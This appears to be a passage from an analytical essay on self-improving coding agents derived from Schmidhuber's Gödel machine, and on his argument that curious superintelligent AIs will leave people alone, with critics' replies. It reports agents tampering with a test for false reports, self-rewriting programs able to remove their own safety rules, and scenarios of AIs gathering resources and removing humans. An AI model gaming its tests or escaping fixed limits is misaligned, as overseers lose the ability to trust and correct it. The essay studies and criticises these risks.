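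Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that supplies its instructions, tools and working routine. The model stays frozen and the agent rewrites the Python. An archive holds every working agent produced so far, beginning with one simple agent, and each round adds a branch:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance and a large number of children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
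2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The outcome is a child.
3. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, to see whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more on the main benchmark, and the strongest candidates go on to 200.
4. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

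After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements also worked with a different language model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

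Two control runs show that the gains came from both letting modified agents make further changes and keeping an archive of old agents. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. Without the archive, each version could build only on the latest one, so a bad change made later improvement harder. Performance dipped twice along the line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench. Schmidhuber's target theorem avoids changes that hinder later improvement by taking into account everything the old searcher would find later. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes no such forecast, so it keeps its old agents in case one of them turns out to be useful.

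The measurements are noisy. On 60 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 6.5 points. One child could easily beat its parent by three points through luck, but luck doesn't explain a rise from 20 to 50 percent.

The design also assumes, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge, that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks gets better at improving itself. The agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. In that respect the system is closer to Hutter's methods, which have fixed proof searchers, than to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

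According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that helped develop the system, some of the system's agents interfered with a test for false reports instead of correcting the fault. The researchers caught this in the archive's record of changes. A Gödel machine whose utility function counts stacked crates would reject a rewrite that only inflates the recorded count, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents only by their recorded scores.

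### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber returned to the subject in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the ICLR conference that lists him last of eight authors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues challenge the assumption that a high-scoring agent is a good parent. They found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. As The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains, an apparently weaker agent may produce a better line of descendants than a strong performer.

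The remedy is to rate an agent by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define the *clade metaproductivity* of an agent *a* as

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

where *C*(*a*) is the clade that will exist once the search has used up its budget, and *U* is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves. In words, it is the expected score of the best agent that will ever come out of this branch.

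Nobody can calculate that in advance, so the system estimates it by pooling the test results of all descendants so far. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 4 of 20 each, while agent B solves 8 and its three children solve 14 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as a parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B, because the pooled rates are 30 percent for A's clade and 62.5 percent for B's.

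A theorem shows that a search with access to the true values of CMP could reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions about which rewrites to accept, because in the machine's target theorem a rewrite's value also depends on everything it leads to. This result holds only if the quality of the final agent is all that counts, tests are repeatable and independent of one another, and every modification uses one unit of budget. Schmidhuber's standard utility function adds up reward over a whole lifetime, so the result covers a special case of his machine.

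The bigger gap is between the true values and the estimates. An average over the descendants so far can miss a branch whose one outstanding member has yet to appear, and no proof limits the error for any particular choice. The evidence for the approach is experimental. On SWE-bench Verified (the human-checked set that the Darwin Gödel Machine also used) and on Polyglot, it outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents and used less computing time. Wang and colleagues also evolved an agent with the small model GPT-5 mini, then ran it with GPT-5 on another version of SWE-bench, where it matched the best officially checked agents that people had designed.

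### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Both systems keep the test fixed, and an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", as Alex Iacob put it in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*. Once agents solve nearly every task, or find ways to cheat, the scores are no longer useful for guiding the search. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no benchmark.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluator evolve as well. The evaluator is itself an AI agent that reviews code, papers or proofs. As the two evolve together, evaluators could become more lenient and praise increasingly poor work. Two rules guard against this.

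The search runs in epochs, and the evaluator stays the same within each one so that all agents face the same standard. Meanwhile, the system tests possible replacements for the evaluator on a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a replacement takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on those examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different evaluators can't be meaningfully combined. If each measured score is within 2 points of the true score, the new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse than the old one on the fixed examples.

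On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the best agent solved 82.1 percent of tasks that the search had never used. A Huxley-style search with fixed evaluation reached 75.0 percent, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 68.8 percent at the same reasoning effort without any search. In paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. The judges were a panel of AI reviewers, so the increase shows that the papers appealed more to such reviewers, not necessarily that they were better science. Iacob and colleagues reduced AI reviewers' bias toward machine-written papers by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting those that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine authors.

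The fixed examples serve roughly the same purpose as the old utility function in Schmidhuber's design, where the machine can adopt a new goal only if the old goal justifies the change. They are a much weaker safeguard, because an evaluator can match every trusted answer and still misjudge the kind of work that only later, stronger agents will produce.

### What a passed test covers

All three systems give up the guarantee about the future. Even if an agent solves 200 test tasks in a row, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row. The count starts again after each rewrite, because the rewritten agent is a different program.

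The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Unlike a target theorem, a benchmark score gives no information about how a rewrite made ten generations later will perform on tasks no one has thought of yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closest to filling this gap, but its evidence also comes only from descendants that already exist.

### Is theorem proving still too hard?

Researchers usually accept this loss because proofs are too hard to find. Schmidhuber answered that some useful proofs may be easy and that the machine can speed up its own search, but for two decades there was little evidence for either claim.

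By late 2026 AI systems were finding and writing proofs on a much larger scale. In September an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). The next month Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

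This largely removes Steunebrink's objection about intractable search, at least as a general claim about proofs. No search through programs in order of length would have reached 17 million lines. A Gödel machine could also use an AI prover without trusting it, because its six instructions for building proofs allow only correct steps, whoever or whatever proposes them. Checking the steps takes little computing time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

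The other objections remain even when provers can handle harder problems, as the certification shows. The Lean and Mathlib communities had to establish that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. Software can settle the last three, but for the first they relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the formal statement.

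Such errors are common enough to matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examined 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who knew only that the code had passed the checker could easily have thought it proved more than it did.

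A utility function is much harder to vet than the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means, but there is no comparable agreement on a formula for what people want from a powerful machine.

The axioms are a further problem. According to Sutherland, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on three, all standard in Lean and none about the physical world. A Gödel machine also needs accurate axioms about its hardware, rewards and environment. To prove that the new testing tool will help a coding agent, it would need axioms about how a particular language model reacts to the tool and which tasks users will bring. Researchers know such things only from measurement. They could include the measurements as probabilistic axioms, but the conclusion would then be no more reliable than the tests that produced them.

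Better provers should therefore help most with changes whose effects stay inside the computer, such as replacing a routine with a faster one that provably gives the same output. They don't help with the Löbian obstacle, which comes from logic rather than a shortage of computing power. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes set theory, so trust in these programs still depends on assumptions outside the logic that they check.

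### Equivalence with the Gödel machine

The equivalence that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proved in July 2026 depends on their construction, which starts from a program that simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and produces a modified version of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, ensures that such programs exist.

To obtain the equivalence, they replace two parts of the program. The new evaluator accepts a change only with a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the new modifier is Schmidhuber's proof searcher. The resulting program starts from the same code as a Gödel machine, goes through the same sequence of rewrites, and behaves identically between rewrites. Everything the optimality theorem depends on also carries over, because the equivalence requires building the Gödel machine's essential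 parts into the program first. The equivalence does not turn a language model that edits its own code into a Gödel machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also find no evidence that current models have the complete access to their own workings that the construction requires.

A corollary of their work applies more directly to systems already running. A program that can rewrite all of its source can in principle rewrite any safety rule in it, as well as the evaluator meant to protect that rule. A Gödel machine likewise relies on its own judgment to protect its goal. An unconditional rule has to be outside the program, in hardware or surrounding software that the program cannot write to. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed archive rules and the Red Queen Gödel Machine's fixed examples are outside the agents' control in this way. These fixed parts make both systems less general than Schmidhuber's design,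 but they are also the natural place to put a limit that the agents cannot remove.

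## Schmidhuber's argument that curious AIs will leave people alone, and its critics, 2010 to 2026

Schmidhuber's public case for optimism depends mostly on a prediction about what very advanced AIs will find interesting, not on limits of that kind. The prediction grew out of his work since 1990 on artificial curiosity, a reward that a learning system gives itself for improving its model of the world.

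### A reward for learning

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes an agent that stores everything it has observed and done. A program called the compressor looks for regularities in this history and uses them to describe it more briefly. Newton's law of gravity, for example, fits into a short piece of code, and an agent that has the law needs far fewer bits to record how apples fall. Regularities in the past usually help predict the future, so an agent that compresses better has usually learned something about the world.

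The curiosity reward is the number of bits that the latest improvement saves:

$$r_{int}(t+1) = C\bigl(p(t),\,h(\le t+1)\bigr) - C\bigl(p(t+1),\,h(\le t+1)\bigr)$$

Here *h*(≤*t*+1) is the history up to step *t*+1, *p*(*t*) and *p*(*t*+1) are the old and new compressors, and *C* is the number of bits each needs to describe that history. If the observations took 1,000 bits and now take 900, the reward is 100. If the next improvement brings them down to 870, the reward is 30. Once the agent has nothing left to learn from them, the reward is zero. Both compressors have to describe the same history, because otherwise new data would look like a loss of skill.

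A second program, the controller, chooses the agent's actions and learns which ones bring the most curiosity reward. The agent gets bored in the dark, where it soon predicts everything it sees, and in front of a screen of white noise, which it never learns to predict. According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent also abandons a subject when learning more about it takes more effort than learning about something else. It may therefore lose interest in a subject long before it fully understands it.

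The formula rewards an agent only for the bits it saves. Suppose that one experiment would save 100 bits and poison a lake, while another would save 90 and do no damage. A purely curious agent would choose the first. Schmidhuber's framework lets a designer add an external reward to the curiosity reward, and a penalty of 20 for poisoning lakes would reverse the choice. But then the penalty would protect the lake, rather than the agent's curiosity, and somebody would have to think of it beforehand.

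### What Schmidhuber has said about the risk

In 2011 a member of the online forum LessWrong emailed AI researchers questions about risk and posted their answers. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber put the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at "Low for the next few months", a joke that left the longer term open. He thought there was a high probability in the next few decades that an AI of roughly human level would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, mostly because some of his own work seemed "almost there". His examples included the Gödel machine and his curious, creative machines. He treated curiosity here as a possible cause of an intelligence explosion, but did not offer it as a reason people would survive one.

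Schmidhuber answered the question about friendly AI with the passage he later used against Chalmers, adding that users' goals for their AIs would often conflict at least partly with human goals. Physical resources would determine which goals helped AIs multiply and dominate. The survivors would define in hindsight which values were "good".

One forum member agreed with all this and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the seemingly obvious conclusion that anyone who found a practical recipe for such machines should not publish it. The interviewer offered to send a follow-up question, but another member advised against it because criticism from laypeople might put a prominent researcher off the whole subject. The first member's objection is serious, because Schmidhuber's prediction that many users will choose many goals assumes that "somebody posts the recipe", and researchers can decide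 whether to post it. If others could find the recipe independently, secrecy would only cause a delay, but that might still be worthwhile.

By 2017 Schmidhuber was making the argument that people now associate with him, that superintelligent AIs will be interested mainly in other superintelligent AIs. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that most beings are most interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with, and he gave frogs and politicians as examples. He added that people are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

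Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* shows a different reason for his calm. He has been trying since the 1980s to build something that can replace him, and regards this as humanity's natural next step. He says people will no longer be the summit of creation, and doubts that they should want to be. He also predicts that AIs will spread through the Milky Way, which he finds wonderful, and concludes that nobody has reason to worry. This conclusion is a judgment about what would be good, so someone who cares chiefly about whether people survive could accept all his predictions and still worry.

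Schmidhuber gave both sides of his argument in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Jacob Koshy's interview with him for the newspaper The Hindu in December 2017. He said AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilization, but in the long run will care much more about one another and will emigrate to space. Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* reports that Schmidhuber told CNBC he had talked to Elon Musk "for hours" to allay Musk's fears, and had argued that AIs would at some point lose interest in humans.

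In June 2023, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), Schmidhuber called the open letters warning about AI "weird" and suspected some signatories of seeking attention. But MLST's notes for the episode also have him saying "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". He supported research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, but expected limits to how far anyone could control the goals of advanced systems. The podcast released another part of the conversation in January 2025. Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) summarizes him as arguing that AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins and motivated to protect life, but more interested in other AIs and in space.

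The curiosity formula predicts that an agent will be strongly interested in a new subject and less interested as it learns it, so the formula can explain both fascination and indifference. The wish to protect life does not follow from the formula, which gives an agent a reason to preserve a source of information only while the agent is still learning from it. The formula also doesn't support the idea that AIs prefer their own kind, which rests on the comparison with frogs and politicians. A curious agent would prefer other AIs only if it could learn more from them.

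"Dismissal" describes Schmidhuber's tone about warning letters and films in which robots make war on people, but not his whole position. He has said that AIs' goals may conflict with human goals, that nobody can prove people will stay safe, and that efforts to restrict the world to friendly AIs will probably fail. He denies that these points justify alarm.

### Is curiosity a reason to keep people alive?

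In the talk transcribed in organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber argues that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will never become as smart as those that have it. The smartest AIs would therefore be artificial scientists, and he says they will be "super interested in how they emerged" from human civilization.

The argument has some merit, because living people keep producing behavior that no archive contains, and an AI that destroyed them before studying them would lose data it could never recover. But scientists sometimes cage and dissect the animals they are interested in. An AI with that kind of interest might keep a few thousand people under observation rather than leave all eight billion alone. Schmidhuber's first rule for a curious agent is to store all its data, so the more thoroughly the agent had recorded humanity, the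 less it would need living people. A faster learner would also lose its need for them sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky put a more technical objection to Schmidhuber in the questions after a talk on compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit. An agent that maximizes compression progress could build a device that encrypts very regular data, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key. If the device encrypts a million zeros, the output looks random, and the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Once it has the key, it can describe the same output with a short decryption program and the instruction "a million zeros". The reward is nearly a million bits, and the device can start again with a new key. The agent learns nothing about the world this way, but it gets more reward than it would from studying people.

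A designer could change the formula to rule out this device. But an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, including sources of reward its designer never imagined, and Schmidhuber's argument holds only if people remain among the highest-scoring sources.

In 2023 Musk made a similar argument, saying that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give an AI precisely that motive, and that even if somebody did, people are not the most efficient arrangement of matter for producing knowledge. Their second point applies equally to Schmidhuber's version. The first applies less well to a Gödel machine, whose designer writes the utility function explicitly, than to a neural network that acquires its motives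 in training.

### Ants, frogs and what stands in the way

Schmidhuber's other claim, that AIs will lose interest in people, does not depend on fascination. It fits ordinary experience in that people mostly ignore ants, but they still pour concrete over ants' nests. Ants survive because they are tiny, numerous and quick to breed, and live in many places nobody wants to build on. Humans are large, breed slowly and depend on farmland, fresh water and a stable climate, which makes them more like the animals that have done badly under human dominance.

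Schmidhuber told Koshy that there are still lots of frogs, though people are much smarter. But the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists about two in five amphibian species as threatened with extinction, even though hardly anyone wishes frogs harm. Asked in the same interview whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, Schmidhuber said no, then conceded that people have accidentally exterminated many species, some without knowing they existed. He took comfort in the absence of a war like those in the films, but extinction by accident is little better for a species than extinction by war.

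Chalmers had made the general point in 2010 with his example of a superintelligence that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) explains why such neutrality could be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier for an AI to reach with more matter and energy, and harder to reach if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable system will tend to gather resources and protect itself unless its designers specifically counteract these tendencies. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has also warned that gaining control is a useful subgoal for nearly any goal. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk skeptical of such fears, restates the extreme version, in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material. Omohundro, Hinton and Idle Words were not replying to Schmidhuber.

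Schmidhuber answers the general argument by saying that conflict arises between beings that share goals and have to fight over them, which is why the worst enemy of a man is another man. AIs and people, he says, will want different things. But parties with different goals can still need the same resources. Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom that robots get hungry too, because they have to secure their battery supply. AIs and people with no interest in each other can still compete for electricity, for example when a data center and a city rely on the same power station.

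### Most resources are in space

Schmidhuber's best reply to the argument about resources is that Earth has few of them compared with space. He told Koshy that space offers a billion times more sunlight, and that AIs that want to build more and bigger AIs will go where the matter and energy are. The figure is about right, since Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share.

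How reassuring this is depends on whether the AI values people at all. If it had even a slight preference for their survival, it would spare them, because it would be giving up very little. Without that preference, it would have no reason to give up even that much, except that taking the planet from people who resisted would also take effort. An indifferent AI might decide that clearing people out is not worth the trouble, as people often do with ants.

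The early period is more dangerous than this long-run comparison suggests. An AI with no factories in space cannot use the sunlight there. It has to build its first rockets and robots with metal and power from Earth, and during that time people can also reach nearly everything it can. In September 2026, Schmidhuber wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that software-based self-improvement had become practical, but that full self-improvement would require "self-improving hardware" in the physical world. An AI at this early stage therefore has a strong reason to acquire mines, power plants and chip factories, all of which are on Earth.

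AIs could still affect Earth after moving into space. They could collect sunlight close to the Sun and reduce what reaches the planet, even if they had no interest in who lived there. The argument from space therefore holds only if AIs leave before they have used much of Earth and their later projects do not disturb it from outside.

### Many AIs instead of one

According to Metacast, Schmidhuber expects many kinds of AI with different goals, competing and collaborating intensely with one another. He considers the single all-controlling AI that writers worried about a takeover often imagine unrealistic. Rivals could keep any one AI from seizing everything, and some AIs might have reasons to ally with people.

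A commenter on the 2011 interview saw a contradiction here. If an AI can become massively superhuman within hours, why wouldn't the first to do so take over before the others caught up? Another commenter answered that the world is big and already has large differences in power, and that an AI without physical means could run into many practical problems. That reply is fair, and Schmidhuber's later emphasis on hardware supports it, because a chip factory can't be built within hours.

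Schmidhuber himself described a danger of such competition in 2011, though. If physical resources determine which AIs multiply, those that gather resources fastest will come to dominate, whatever their first designers intended. An AI that gives up land or energy for people is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. The same pressure could work against curiosity, since an AI that uses energy to study the history of civilization may lose out to one that uses it to build copies of itself. Some curiosity would help AIs compete by leading to better technology, but the kind Schmidhuber relies on, fascination with where AIs came from, has no obvious competitive benefit.

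A balance of power among AIs also does little to determine how bystanders fare. When large powers compete, those too weak to affect the outcome can do well if both sides want their support, or badly if they live on the battlefield. If AIs will have little to do with humans, as Schmidhuber claims, they are less likely to want human support, and humans are less likely to do well.

### Customers and hydrogen bombs

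Two of his reasons mainly concern the near future. In the MLST interview he said that AI development has "a tremendous bias towards good AI", because companies sell systems that people find useful. He told CNBC that about 95 percent of AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and happier.

Commercial pressure is real, since no buyer wants a medical system that harms patients. But it works only through what customers can see, so, like a benchmark, it has little influence over how a system will act in circumstances no customer has encountered. Buyers also do not suffer all the harm their purchases cause. A company may be satisfied with an AI that wins contracts in ways that harm everyone else.

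This commercial pressure would also weaken once AIs stop being tools and pursue their own goals, as Schmidhuber expects in the long term. An AI that no longer needs customers has no commercial reason to please them. Schmidhuber also holds that the freest AIs will be the smartest. If he is right, companies competing to sell the smartest systems will have an incentive to give them that freedom.

Schmidhuber told the podcast that he was much more worried about nuclear weapons, a 60-year-old technology that could destroy civilization within two hours without any AI. As advice about where to direct attention, this is reasonable, since the bombs exist and a superintelligence that pursues its own goals does not, but it has no bearing on how dangerous such an AI would be. Asked in 2011 how AI compared with other existential risks, he guessed that AI risks were "less predictable", which is in tension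 with confidence that they are smaller.

### Nothing makes a Gödel machine curious

The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's best-known design for a self-improving AI, does not have to be curious. The appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* explains that it can maximize curiosity reward if its designer writes the formula for that reward in as the utility function. The designer could also write in the number of crates stacked in a warehouse, and the machine would preserve that goal through every rewrite.

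Schmidhuber would probably answer, as he argues in the same paper, that a universal problem solver can find out by itself whether curiosity is useful in its environment and behave accordingly. A machine that stacks crates would gain from understanding forklifts, electricity and perhaps the people who own the warehouse. He recommends building curiosity in from the start only because a machine with limited computing power would otherwise waste time discovering that curiosity is useful.

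But this kind of curiosity is only a means to another goal, and it stops when learning more no longer serves that goal. The crate stacker would study people until it could predict how they affect the supply of crates. It would have no reason to study how life began, and if it concluded that people got in the way of stacking, its knowledge of them would make it better at removing them. The argument that curious AIs will spare people therefore applies, at most, to machines that value knowledge for its own sake, and Schmidhuber himself said in 2011 that many users would choose machines with other goals.
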